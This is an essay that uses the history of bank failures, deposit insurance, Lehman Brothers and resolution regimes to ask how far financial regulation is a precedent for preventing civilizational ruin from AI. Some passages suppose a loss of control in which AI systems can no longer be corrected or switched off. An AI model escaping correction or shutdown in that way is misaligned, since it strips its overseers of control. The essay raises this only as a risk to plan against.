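# Firm Insolvency and Civilizational Ruin: How Far Financial Regulation Is a Precedent for AI

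## What happens when a bank fails, and how civilizational ruin differs

Financial regulation is the body of law and supervision that governs banks, insurers and markets. Much of it concerns how often banks may fail, who pays when one does, and how to stop the trouble from spreading. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed applying some of its tools, such as compulsory insurance and safety buffers modelled on those of banks, to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some people in the field also fear civilizational ruin, which is unlike any bank failure. It means human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers.

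Regulators can tolerate a bank's failure because other people and institutions remain to absorb the loss and carry on. Civilizational ruin might leave nobody to do so. How far financial regulation is a precedent for AI therefore depends on whether the things each financial tool needs to work would still exist if the loss fell on everyone.

### Who bears the losses

A bank's assets are mostly the loans it has made and the securities it has bought. Its funding comes from depositors, who can usually withdraw their money at short notice, from bondholders, who have lent for a fixed term, and from shareholders, who own the bank. The shareholders' funding is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses first. A bank is insolvent when its assets are worth less than what it owes. It is illiquid when it cannot pay what is due now, even if its assets are worth more than its debts.

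A bank with assets of 100 might be funded by deposits of 80, bonds of 12 and shares of 8. It then owes 92 and has capital of 8. If borrowers default and its assets lose 15 in value, the bank has 85 but still owes 92, so it is insolvent. The shareholders lose all 8, the bondholders lose the remaining 7, and the depositors lose nothing.

If the bank loses 25, its shares and bonds together absorb only 20, which leaves assets of 75 against deposits of 80. A deposit insurer, a scheme that repays the customers of failed banks, pays depositors the full 80, recovers 75 from the assets and bears the remaining loss of 5.

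| | Before the loss | After a loss of 15 | After a loss of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 85 | 75 |
| Shareholders keep | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bondholders keep | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Depositors keep | 80 | 80 | 80, of which 5 from the insurer |

The law sets the order in which losses fall. Smith (2026), writing as the Bank of England's executive director for resolution, explains in *Planning to fail* that losses follow the ranking of creditors in insolvency, and that shareholders and unsecured creditors bear them before the public does. For simplicity, the example assumes that every deposit falls under the insurer's limit, which in Britain is £120,000 for each eligible depositor, and that the assets sell for what they are worth. They often sell for less in a hurried sale, and the Bank of England has cited an estimate that insolvency can destroy around 20% of a firm's value.

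The example also uses a higher ratio of capital to assets than is typical for banks. A loss of 5% of assets would wipe out the capital of the banking system, as Woods (2023) pointed out in *Bank failures*, a speech he gave as head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank supervisor.

A bank can fail because it runs short of cash, before anyone has established that it is insolvent. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but borrowers repay mortgages over decades, so a bank facing many withdrawals at once has to sell assets quickly, perhaps at a loss. Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender with many technology customers, failed this way in March 2023. It held long-dated bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. On Woods's account, its capital ratio looked healthy until it had to sell them. It then tried and failed to raise new capital, and its depositors, most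 of them uninsured, rushed to withdraw their money. Credit Suisse, a far larger bank, had plenty of capital and liquidity on paper before its own run began. Regulators can require banks to hold more cash and stable funding, but Woods conceded that this only makes runs less likely. Banks therefore also need a lender of last resort, a central bank that lends to sound firms when nobody else will.

### What is left when the bank is gone

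Suppose the bank in the example closes for good after losing 25. Its surviving borrowers still owe their debts, and whoever buys the loans will collect the payments. New tenants move into its buildings. Its staff can use their skills at another bank, and its customers can open accounts elsewhere. Its rivals are still in business, and the courts can still settle who owes what to whom. Investigators can also work out what went wrong, and every other bank can use what they learn.

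The British arm of Silicon Valley Bank shows how much can depend on these survivors. Many of its customers were small technology firms that would have been unable to pay their staff on Monday morning. HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, bought the failed firm, and the payments went through. Officials then studied the episode. Smith concludes from it that modern runs leave authorities only days to act, and she credits it with leading to a 2025 law under which the banking industry pays to recapitalise small banks that fail.

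Three conditions make a failure of this kind tolerable: an outside backstop, a successor and a second attempt. A backstop is an outside party that can bear the failing party's losses or supply what it lacks. The bank in the example has a deposit insurer, which can bear a loss of 5 because it is funded by other banks that have not failed. If the bank had only been short of cash, a central bank could have lent it some. The successor is whichever rival takes over the bank's loans and accounts. Society gets a second attempt, although the old shareholders do not, because other people can found banks under rules that take account of the first one's mistakes.

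In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that cannot be left once entered, such as that of a gambler who has lost all his money and cannot borrow more. Insolvency is not an absorbing state, because new owners can put in money or an authority can convert a bank's debts into shares. Liquidation is absorbing for the firm, but the banking system continues without it.

All three conditions concern the failed bank's surroundings, so they can weaken even if the bank itself does not change. HSBC could buy a failed bank in March 2023 because HSBC was sound. Woods warned that a willing buyer may not appear so quickly next time. If most banks failed together, the firms that ought to buy failed banks and pay the insurer's bills would be among the failures.

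### The regulators' position

This is why British regulators tolerate the failure of individual banks but not systemic crises. In his speech on 16 October 2023, Woods denied that Britain had a "zero-failure" regime for individual banks, and said in the same passage that it had "zero appetite for systemic financial crises".

Woods defended the first view by arguing that only two policies could abolish bank failures. One would ban nearly all risk-taking by banks, which would cut off much of the credit that households and businesses use. The other would rescue every bank that got into trouble, which he thought fiscally, socially and morally unsustainable. Rescues also create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Under one version of the ban, known as narrow banking, a bank that takes deposits may hold only very safe assets such as government bonds.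 According to the Bank of England's text of the speech, this would make failure less likely but still possible.

The regulators therefore measure success by financial stability rather than by the number of failures. Woods defined financial stability as the ability of households and businesses to access vital financial services in bad times as well as good. Failures should be fairly rare, should not spread, and should be well managed. In a process called resolution, a public authority manages a bank's failure and keeps its vital services running.

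Regulators can let one bank fail only because they intend to keep the others running. Those other banks supply the failed bank's buyer, the insurer's money and new jobs for its staff. Financial regulation therefore tolerates the failure of a single bank but not of the whole system, and anyone who applies this position to AI has to include both parts. The tolerance alone would suggest that regulators accept disaster in exchange for useful services, and that AI developers deserve the same latitude.

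"Zero appetite" describes an aim rather than a measured probability, and no regulator has reduced the chance of a systemic crisis to zero. Woods's evidence was an estimate that British banks hold enough capital to survive a global recession worse than that of 2008. This is reassuring about similar recessions but is weaker evidence about other shocks.

Even a systemic banking crisis falls well short of civilizational ruin. When banks across the world got into distress in 2007 and 2008, governments bailed them out with public money, so the backstop moved from the insurer to the state. Parliament was then able to try again, passing new laws on failing banks in 2008 and 2009.

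| What fails | Outside backstop | Successor | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank | Deposit insurer, central bank | A buyer or rival bank | New banks, amended rules |
| Much of the banking system, as in 2008 | Governments | Rescued and restructured banks | New laws on bank failure |
| Civilization, permanently | Perhaps none | Perhaps none | None |

### Why ruin may meet none of the conditions

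Extinction is the simplest case. Insurers, central banks and treasuries consist of people and their promises to one another, so extinction would leave nobody to pay, to take over or to learn. A permanent collapse might leave survivors, but without the courts, markets and tax systems through which one party compensates another for a loss. After a loss of control, people and even institutions might survive under AI systems that people could no longer correct or switch off. A central bank could still exist, but it could not restore people's authority over those systems.

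The bank can bear a loss of 25 partly because the loss is money, which an outside party can replace. Such backstops may fail at losses far smaller than civilizational ruin. In the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. The passage is quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

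Ruin is an absorbing state by definition, because the term covers only catastrophes from which civilization "never recovers". Scholars still dispute which real catastrophes would qualify, since a given disaster might leave survivors able to rebuild, or some other successor, which is why the table includes a "perhaps". The contrast with a bank holds either way, because one can name a bank's insurer, buyer and court in advance but would have to argue that civilization has any equivalents.

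### An AI developer's bankruptcy is an ordinary failure

An AI company can go broke like any other firm, and people sometimes discuss this alongside AI catastrophe, though the two are quite different. Character.AI, a chatbot platform, filed for bankruptcy in the United States in October 2026 and agreed to sell some assets to Walt Disney for $20 million, according to Reuters' *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026). The details in Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* are much like those of the failed bank. The company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Disney's offer, for a licence to the company's intellectual property, was an opening bid that others could beat. Disney had already hired several of the technical staff and the former chief executive. The service stayed online while the company looked for a buyer, and a Delaware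 court oversaw the process.

Some of the harm in such a failure is irreversible. Some lawsuits against Character.AI allege that its chatbots encouraged children towards suicide and self-harm, and a court cannot undo a death by dividing money among families. The three conditions describe a failure's effect on society at large, which may be able to tolerate a loss that is permanent for the people who suffered it.

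Character.AI was not a frontier developer, but people have reasoned the same way about companies that are. In November 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disowned his finance chief's suggestion that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote in a post quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*, adding that other companies would carry on. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the same point. According to Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, he listed at least five major American developers of frontier models, any of which could replace one that failed.

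A month earlier, The Economist's *Much of AI boom depends on one company* considered what would happen if OpenAI went bankrupt. The shareholders would lose their money, though 45 of the 149 investors also backed Anthropic. About 4,500 employees would be left with worthless stock options but would easily find other work. Oracle would lose $300 billion in contracted business, while most chipmakers would sell to other customers. The magazine judged the risk manageable unless OpenAI failed because the technology itself had disappointed, in which case its rivals would be in trouble too.

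Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the US government instead take over the companies if they fail and run them as national laboratories. They also observe that open-source and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind the leaders.

A developer's bankruptcy might be systemic rather than ordinary. Axios (2025) reported that Nvidia's chips serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so if OpenAI failed and demand for chips fell, lenders could be left holding assets worth much less than the loans. The first half of the regulators' position would not cover such a bankruptcy, but it would still be a financial crisis, with central banks and governments outside it. Altman himself distinguished commercial failure from dangers such as a nation-scale cyberattack using AI. He would leave the first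 to the market, but CIOL reported that he thought only governments could act effectively against the second.

Anthropic's prospectus lists both kinds of risk. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company's computing costs are largely fixed while its revenue depends on use, so slow growth could strain its liquidity and lead to default. The prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", including the risk that increasingly autonomous systems could do harm at scale without human intervention (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list risks liberally before they sell shares, and the passage gives no probability, but it does show that a developer treats the two dangers as separate.

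In practice, a developer might also be highly profitable on the day its system caused a catastrophe, so regulators would have had no warning from any measure of its solvency. Nor does bankruptcy remove a dangerous system from the world. When a bank fails, it is good that its assets survive and find a buyer. An AI model can also outlive its developer, but if the model is the source of the danger, the buyer acquires the danger too.

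## 1866 to 1988: Financial safeguards added after failures

Deposit insurers and lenders of last resort help make bank failures tolerable today. Governments and central banks created them after earlier failures had done great damage. This history could suggest that financial regulators learn by trial and error, need many failures to learn from, and so offer little guidance on a disaster that nobody survives. Whether that inference holds depends on how each safeguard works and how much its designers learned from earlier failures.

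### Overend Gurney and the lender of last resort

Merchants in Victorian Britain often paid each other with bills of exchange, which were promises to pay a set sum on a later date. A merchant who held a bill for £10 and wanted cash sooner might sell it for £9.50. Overend Gurney was the largest London firm dealing in these bills, and it also bought them for itself with money that depositors could withdraw at short notice. By the 1850s it held as much in deposits as its three main competitors combined, according to *The demise of Overend Gurney* (Sowerbutts, Schneebalg and Hubert, 2016).

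The firm then began lending to shipping lines, ironworks and railways, with few checks on whether they could repay. From late 1860 it lost an average of £500,000 a year. In 1865 its partners turned it into a limited company and sold shares to the public without revealing the bad loans. It was already insolvent, and the shortfall later proved to be £4 million to £5 million on a balance sheet of about £20 million.

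On 9 May 1866 Overend Gurney asked the Bank of England for help. The Bank was then a private company that paid dividends. It sent a committee to inspect the books, concluded that the firm was insolvent and refused. Overend Gurney stopped paying its depositors the next afternoon.

Depositors across London then rushed to withdraw their money from other banks, which turned to the Bank of England for cash. The Bank lent to firms with good security and used up 85% of its cash reserves in three days. An Act of 1844 limited the notes it could issue without gold to back them, so its governors asked William Gladstone, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, to suspend the limit. He agreed, provided that the Bank charged at least 10% interest. The Bank did not need to issue extra notes. *Unto us a lender of last resort is born* (Lewis, 2016) explains that the panic stopped once investors expected the Bank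 to be able to lend.

In *Lombard Street* (1873), Walter Bagehot, the editor of The Economist, used this panic and earlier ones to work out what a central bank should do. Bankers usually summarise his advice as lending freely, to sound firms, on good collateral, at a high rate of interest. The law article *Guarantor of Last Resort* points out that this exact formula does not appear in the book, but each part of it has a reason.

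Bagehot argued that a central bank should lend freely in a panic because a refusal frightens people. If the Bank of England turned away one borrower with good security, he wrote, the news would spread through the money market within half an hour and make the panic worse.

The central bank should lend only to sound firms because a loan cannot cure insolvency. Borrowing adds as much to a firm's debts as to its cash, so a firm that owed more than it owned would still owe more after the loan. Some of its creditors could be repaid in full with the new cash, and the central bank or the remaining creditors would bear their share of the loss.

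Collateral is property that the lender may keep if the borrower does not repay. It protects the central bank from loss, and a firm with good collateral is more likely to be sound. Bagehot wanted the Bank to accept anything that bankers would lend against in ordinary times, because a panic can make even good assets impossible to sell.

The high rate discourages people from borrowing only as a precaution, so the reserve lasts longer for those who need it. Lewis notes that modern economists more often justify the rate as a penalty for imprudence, which gives banks a reason to keep enough cash of their own.

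The failure of Overend Gurney, an unsound firm, started the panic of 1866. This fits badly with Bagehot's view that a central bank could safely refuse to lend to unsound firms because they were too few for their failure to worsen a panic. Bagehot himself wrote, in a passage that *Guarantor of Last Resort* quotes, that in times of alarm "one failure makes many". Central banks also have trouble telling which firms are sound. Danielsson (2026) observes in *Bailouts* that when a bank cannot sell assets everyone recently considered safe, it can be impossible to know at the time whether the bank is illiquid or insolvent.

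### American bank failures and deposit insurance

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could have followed Bagehot's advice in the early 1930s but largely did not. More than 600 banks a year had failed between 1921 and 1929, according to a history of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's origins published by the agency, which now insures American bank deposits. These were mostly small rural banks, and people worried little about them. Then 1,350 banks closed in 1930, 2,293 in 1931, 1,453 in 1932 and 4,000 in 1933. These closures, about 9,100 in all, equalled some 30% of the banks that existed at the end of 1929, according to the encyclopedia article *Banking Panics (1930–1933)*. Depositors lost about $1.3 billion.

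Federal Reserve officials generally blamed the failures on bad management, which they did not think lending could correct. Most of the banks that failed in 1930 were also not members of the Federal Reserve, so its officials felt no responsibility for them. In 1932 the government set up another lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, but Congress soon made it publish the names of the banks that borrowed from it. Depositors took a listing as a sign of weakness and often rushed to withdraw their money, which led many banks to stop asking for loans. By 4 March 1933 every state had declared a bank holiday, and President Roosevelt then closed all the country's banks for several days.

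Bad loans caused some of these failures, but a run can also destroy a bank that would otherwise have paid everyone. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the best-known model of this in 1983, and the following example uses their reasoning with simple numbers.

A bank owes 1 to each of 100 depositors and has put their money into long-term loans. If it holds the loans until the borrowers repay, it receives 105 and can pay each depositor 1.05. If it has to sell all the loans at once, it gets only 80. If it sells some of them, it takes the same proportional loss on those. Depositors who withdraw early get 1 each, in the order they arrive, until the money runs out.

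| Other depositors who withdraw | A depositor who also withdraws gets | A depositor who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.88 |
| All 99 | 0.80 on average | 0 |

If nobody else withdraws, a depositor does best by waiting. But to pay one person 1 today, the bank must sell loans that would have brought in 1.31 later, so every early withdrawal leaves less for those who wait. If everyone else runs, the bank can pay only 80 people, so a depositor who joins the queue has an 80% chance of getting 1, while one who waits gets nothing.

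Each depositor should therefore withdraw if the others do, even if she knows the loans are good. In this example, she should withdraw once she expects more than 16 others to. Fear of a run can thus cause one, and the bank then becomes insolvent even though it could have paid everyone if they had waited.

Now suppose an insurer promises every depositor at least 1, whatever the others do. A depositor can no longer lose by waiting, and she gets 1.05 if the others wait too. Nobody needs to withdraw first, so the bank keeps its loans and the insurer pays nothing. The promise works only if depositors believe it. The insurer would need 20 to pay everyone in a full run, and if depositors knew it had only 5, they would still have a reason to hurry.

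A lender of last resort could stop the same run by lending the bank 100 against its loans, but both it and the depositors would have to know that the loans were good. *Guarantor of Last Resort* argues that if depositors suspect the loans are bad, central bank lending may even encourage them to run, because the central bank takes the best assets as collateral and leaves less for everyone else. A guarantee works whatever the cause of the run, but the guarantor must pay if the loans turn out to be bad.

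Congress created federal deposit insurance in June 1933, and from 1 January 1934 it covered the first $2,500 of each depositor's money. Only nine banks failed in 1934, according to the FDIC, whereas about 4,000 had closed in 1933 and never reopened. Insurance was not the only reason for the fall. The 1933 closures had removed many weak banks, officials had licensed the others before letting them reopen, and the government could by then put capital into banks. But the country has not had another banking crisis as severe as that of the early 1930s, which suggests that the improvement was more than a temporary effect of closing weak banks.

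### Moral hazard and "too big to fail"

Opponents of deposit insurance argued in 1933 that it would remove the penalty for bad management. They had a point, because the possibility of failure gives a bank's owners and creditors a reason to limit its risks.

The bank in the opening example has deposits of 80, bonds of 12 and shares of 8. Suppose its managers could make a gamble with an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 25. The gamble loses 2.5 on average, so society would be better off without it. But the shareholders gain 20 if it succeeds and lose only their 8 if it fails.

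| | If the gamble succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +20 | −8 | +6 |
| Bondholders | 0 | −12 | −6 |
| Deposit insurer | 0 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Total | +20 | −25 | −2.5 |

Bondholders who understand the gamble will demand an extra 12 if it succeeds, to make up for losing 12 if it fails. The shareholders' average gain then falls to zero. If the insurer also demands 5 when the gamble succeeds, the shareholders bear the gamble's entire average loss of 2.5 and will want the managers to turn it down. Creditors discipline a bank by charging for risk or by taking their money elsewhere. If they expect the government to rescue them, they have no reason to do either, and the gamble becomes profitable for the shareholders again.

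In 1984 the American authorities gave creditors good grounds for this expectation. Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, had lost heavily on bad loans and suffered a run. *Ending Bailouts, at Last* (Cochrane and Seru, 2024) recounts that the government protected the bank's bondholders and largest depositors, although they had no formal guarantee. The case gave rise to the phrase "too big to fail". The authorities feared that losses for these creditors would spread the trouble to other banks, many of which had deposits at Continental. The rescue also signalled to creditors of other large banks that they might be safe. Governments did not write detailed plans for winding up such banks until after 2008.

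The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s had more to do with insured deposits. Savings and loan associations were American lenders that mainly financed homes. When interest rates rose, they had to pay more to attract deposits while still earning low, fixed rates on old mortgages. Regulators let many insolvent associations stay open in the hope that they would recover. Their owners had little left to lose by taking more risks, and insured depositors had little reason to withdraw their money. A 1983 estimate put the cost of repaying the depositors of failed associations at $25 billion. The eventual cost of dealing with the troubled associations was about $124 billion, according to figures cited by Cochrane and Seru.

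Cochrane and Seru, who argue for much less government protection of creditors, compare public rescues to a town's firehouse. People who trust it may neglect their fire extinguishers and store petrol in the basement, so if the firehouse itself burns down, they are worse off than they were without it. The comparison leaves out how many fires the firehouse puts out. Still, any backstop can lead people to take risks that it later proves too small to cover.

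### Herstatt and the 1988 capital accord

Capital requirements limit moral hazard by making the owners put more of their own money at risk. If the bank in the example had equity of 25, its shareholders would bear the whole loss when the gamble failed, so they would want the managers to decline it, whatever the creditors expected from the government.

International cooperation on such rules began with the failure of Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost large sums trading currencies. German authorities closed it on the afternoon of 26 June 1974. Some of its trading partners had already paid it in Deutsche marks but had not yet received the dollars it owed them in return, because it was still morning in New York. The central bank governors of the main industrial countries responded that year by creating the Basel Committee, where national supervisors agree on common standards. The committee's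 first agreement, in 1975, divided up the supervision of banks' foreign offices.

The committee's capital accord of 1988 followed a different problem. Large banks had lent heavily to Latin American governments that then struggled to repay, and supervisors saw that these banks had too little capital for their risks. The accord required internationally active banks to have capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets:

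capital ÷ (each asset × its risk weight, added together) ≥ 8%

A loan to a company had a weight of 100%, a home mortgage 50%, and a US government bond 0%. A bank therefore needed capital of 8 for 100 in company loans, 4 for 100 in mortgages, and none for US government bonds.

The weights dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers would not repay. They required no capital against the risk that rising interest rates would reduce the value of long-dated assets, although rising rates had just ruined many savings and loan associations. The same risk brought down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The accord also did not fix the time gap that had hurt Herstatt's trading partners. Banks did not set up a large-scale system to settle both sides of currency trades together until 2002.

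### Did regulators need so many failures?

Much of this history supports the view that finance learned from failure. Bagehot believed that the Bank of England had learned from "painful events" and long argument to keep larger reserves. Its banking reserve fell to £1.2 million in the panic of 1847 and to less than £1 million in the panic of 1857, but was £5.8 million when Overend Gurney failed.

The panic of 1825 was the nearest thing to an experiment. The Bank first tried to protect its reserve by lending as little as possible, which a minister said brought the country within a day of barter. It then lent by every means it could find, and the panic passed. The Bank could compare the results of the two policies only because the country had survived the first one.

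It is less clear that regulators need many failures to learn from. The closure of Herstatt, a single bank of moderate size, was enough to prompt the creation of the Basel Committee. But the United States had more than 5,700 bank closures between 1921 and 1929 without reforming deposit protection nationally. The FDIC reports that many people at the time believed losing these weak banks strengthened the system. Regulators can therefore draw the wrong lesson, or none, even from many survivable failures.

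The idea of deposit insurance also predated the disaster. New York had set up a state scheme in 1829, as the Cato Institute notes, and members of Congress had proposed federal insurance 150 times since 1886, according to another history by the FDIC. The crisis of the 1930s mainly supplied the political support. It also overcame the objections of Senator Carter Glass and others, who had concluded from the collapse of several state schemes that a federal one would fail too.

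Repeated failures make it easier to find out whether a safeguard works. According to the abstract of *The Crisis of 1866*, the London money market had no other serious disruption until 2007–8. The paper credits the Bank of England's willingness to lend in a crisis and its close watch on the borrowers whose bills it bought. Researchers can judge that explanation against many episodes of financial strain over those 140 years, but they could never have such a record for a safeguard against extinction.

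Governments and central banks also repeated earlier mistakes. The Federal Reserve lent too little in the 1930s, although Bagehot had published his advice nearly sixty years earlier. Cochrane and Seru describe a century-long cycle in which governments rescue creditors, write new rules to limit the resulting risks, and then face another crisis once banks find ways around the rules.

Sometimes a safeguard helped to cause the next failure. After the panic of 1857, the Bank of England restricted lending to bill brokers because it thought they relied on it too much. The brokers then had to keep larger reserves, which made their ordinary business less profitable. Sowerbutts and colleagues suggest this may have been one reason Overend Gurney turned to riskier loans.

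These examples weaken any claim that experience reliably makes a system safe, in finance or in AI. But they do not make it safer to go without experience, because if people often learn badly with many chances, it would be unwise to expect them to get everything right with only one.

Bagehot does offer an example of foresight. From 1860 the Bank of England raised its interest rate in larger steps to attract gold from abroad before its reserve ran low. The change was unpopular, and he thought it was the only time the Bank had moved ahead of opinion among merchants. In 1864 the conditions that had produced the panic of 1857 returned, in some respects more severely, but no panic followed.

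This is one case, told by a supporter of the policy, and it does not prove that the larger steps prevented a panic. The Bank was also preparing for a kind of trouble it had seen several times. AI developers could likewise use limited incidents to prepare for worse ones, but only if the worse ones were similar.

Congress introduced deposit insurance half a century before Diamond and Dybvig published their explanation of why it stops bank runs. People can use a safeguard for decades before they understand it well if its early failures are survivable. To prevent civilizational ruin, they would need to understand the danger well enough beforehand.

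### Whether AI could have a lender of last resort

Banks needed cash in May 1866, and the Bank of England could supply it. The limit on new notes was a legal one, and Gladstone could remove it by letter. A modern central bank can supply much more because, as Danielsson explains, it creates the balances that banks use to pay one another. It does not have to collect the money from savers first.

New money can stop a run because the wealth behind the bank's assets still exists. In the example with 100 depositors, the borrowers are still working and will repay 105 if the bank can wait. The central bank only has to cover the delay. It cannot create the goods and services that money buys, so it is much less useful when the underlying wealth has gone. The Federal Reserve created much of the money for the American government's pandemic spending, but someone still had to pay for the rescue. Cochrane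 and Seru estimate that the unexpected inflation that followed cost holders of the government's bonds about 15% of their value.

No institution can create control over AI systems by decree, as a central bank can create money. After a loss of control, a government might cut the electricity to data centres, seize computing power, or use AI systems it still trusted against those it did not. It would have to prepare these measures in advance, and they would depend on equipment and institutions that people still controlled. They could therefore serve as a backstop after a limited incident, in which one developer had lost control of its systems but the authorities still controlled the power supply. A general loss of control might disable the backstop too.

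A promise of rescue would also have less effect with AI than with banks. Depositors may run only because they expect others to, so a credible promise can remove the cause of the run before anyone has to pay. Expecting help would not make an uncontrollable AI system controllable. A promise could still be useful among developers. If each neglects safety because it expects its rivals to do so, their position is somewhat like that of the depositors, and a credible assurance that the others will hold back could change their behavior. But they would need that assurance before a loss of control, since it would not help anyone regain control afterwards.

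## 2008 to 2026: Plans for the failure of large banks, and how they fared

Before 2008, when a large financial firm was failing, the authorities could rescue its creditors, as they had at Continental Illinois, or let the firm go through bankruptcy court. In September 2008 the American authorities let Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, go bankrupt. The panic that followed persuaded governments to develop a third option, a managed failure known as resolution. The plans they wrote have reduced the damage a failing bank can do, but they all rely on somebody outside the bank.

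### Lehman Brothers, a failure without a plan

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, with 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries. Fleming and Sarkar report in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* that the firm's managers had prepared little. They decided in August against hiring bankruptcy lawyers, changed their minds on 10 September and began work on the filing the next day. They delayed partly because they believed that planning for bankruptcy would bring it about. The fear was reasonable, since lenders who hear that a bank has hired bankruptcy lawyers may well ask for their money back.

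The abrupt filing reportedly cut the value of Lehman's estate by as much as $75 billion. Much of the reported loss was on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Lehman had more than 900,000 derivatives trades outstanding, and its bankruptcy allowed its trading partners to end them. Of these trades, 733,000 had ended by 13 November. Fleming and Sarkar also mention the contrary view that the estate lost little on derivatives because the court later threw out some of the trading partners' overstated claims.

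Parts of Lehman nevertheless found buyers quickly. Barclays, a British bank, took over most of the American brokerage on 22 September. The brokerage stayed open that week because the Federal Reserve lent it about $20 billion to $28 billion a day until Barclays took over the lending. Barclays then borrowed up to $48 billion from the Federal Reserve. Nomura, a Japanese bank, bought the European equities business and kept more than 2,400 jobs, according to PwC's *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration)*.

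How much people got back depended on which part of Lehman owed them money.

| Who had a claim | How much they recovered |
|---|---|
| Customers of the American brokerage | 100% |
| Other creditors of the American brokerage, unsecured | 41% |
| Creditors of the London brokerage | 100%, with interest |
| General unsecured creditors of the parent company | 45% by 2019 |
| All outside creditors of the parent and its affiliates | About 31% by 2019 |

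The figures for the American brokerage come from SIPC, the body that protects customers of failed American brokers, which put the customers' share at $106 billion. The London figures come from PwC's *Joint Administrators’ combined progress and final report* (2025), and those for the parent come from Liberty Street Economics' *Creditor Recovery in Lehman’s Bankruptcy* (2019). Lehman Brothers Holdings (2022) announced that outside creditors of the parent and its affiliates had received $96 billion by April 2022.

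A month after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the price of its bonds implied that senior creditors would recover only 9% of their claims. They recovered more, mainly because the economy improved during the long case, which raised the prices of Lehman's loans, property and private investments. Liberty Street Economics calculates that outside creditors received 31% of their claims, but that the delay reduced the value of those payments to between 21% and 26% as of September 2008. By comparison, senior creditors of financial firms that failed between 1982 and 1999 recovered 59% on average. Lehman's London case lasted until 2025, by which time, according to The Spokesman-Review, PwC had earned £1 billion for running it and lawyers had earned another £489 million.

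These recoveries leave out the harm to everyone other than Lehman's creditors. An American money market fund that savers considered as safe as cash held $785 million of Lehman's debt and could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors then rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and the Treasury had to guarantee them. A firm that suddenly stops operating can do great damage even if its creditors recover much of their money.

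### How resolution works

In the United States, the FDIC could already take over a deposit-taking bank and handle nearly every part of its insolvency, but Lehman's parent company fell under ordinary bankruptcy law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Lehman Brothers and IndyMac* explains. In 2010 Congress extended the FDIC's power to companies like Lehman. Britain had no resolution regime before the crisis, during which its government put £137 billion of public money into the financial sector.

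A British bank can now enter resolution only if its supervisor finds that it is failing or likely to fail and the Bank of England concludes that nothing else is reasonably likely to save it (Bank of England, 2023). The Bank of England must also decide that resolution is in the public interest. If it is not, the bank enters a modified insolvency procedure that pays insured depositors first.

The authorities try to do the main work over a weekend, while markets are closed, so that customers find the bank open on Monday. Their approach depends largely on the bank's size. Smith explains that since January 2026 banks with more than £40 billion of assets should expect a bail-in, in which the Bank of England writes down a failing bank's shares and debts or converts the debts into shares. Banks with less than £25 billion will usually go through the insolvency procedure. For banks in between, the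 Bank of England chooses in advance between a bail-in and a transfer to another bank. If the Bank of England cannot find a buyer, it can move the business into a "bridge bank" that it owns until it finds one.

If the bank in the opening example, with deposits of 80, bonds of 12 and shares of 8, loses 15, its assets are worth 7 less than it owes. In a bail-in, the authorities cancel the old shares, write off 7 of the bonds and convert the other 5 into new shares.

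| | Before the loss | After a loss of 15 | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bonds | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Capital | 8 | −7 | 5, owned by the former bondholders |

The bondholders lose 7, as they would in an orderly liquidation, but nobody has to sell the bank's assets in a hurry and the depositors can keep using their accounts. If the bondholders lose more than they would have in insolvency, the law entitles them to compensation, which the Treasury pays and later recovers from the banking industry.

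The bank is solvent again, though its capital is only 5.9% of its assets, down from 8%. Depositors might doubt that this is enough. If the bank had started with bonds of 14 and deposits of 78, the bail-in would have left it with capital of 7, or 8.2% of its assets. Regulators therefore require large banks to issue enough loss-absorbing debt in advance to cover losses and then rebuild capital. The debt must have at least a year left to run, because investors due their money sooner might be repaid before the bank failed.

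A bank in resolution also needs its contracts to stay in force. British law stops trading partners from cancelling merely because the bank has entered resolution, and the Bank of England can suspend other rights to terminate for up to two business days. Lehman's trading partners had been free to cancel at once.

Bail-in turns debt into shares but brings in no cash. If depositors keep withdrawing money, the bank still needs a lender, usually the central bank. So even a bank that has issued all the required debt cannot fully insure itself.

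Large banks must write plans, known as living wills, for how the authorities could wind them up or restructure them. A plan must identify the bank's vital services, the staff and computer systems that each one needs, and where money would come from during the first days. British banks assess their own preparations, and the Bank of England publishes its verdict on them. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of five of the largest banks in April 2016 and told them to fix the faults. The agencies could have restricted the business of any bank that failed to do so. Some people now propose living wills for AI developers too.

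Compulsory plans also deal with the fear that had stopped Lehman's managers from preparing. Lenders can take a bankruptcy plan as a sign of trouble if only troubled banks make one, but not if every large bank must.

### Firms that are hard to replace

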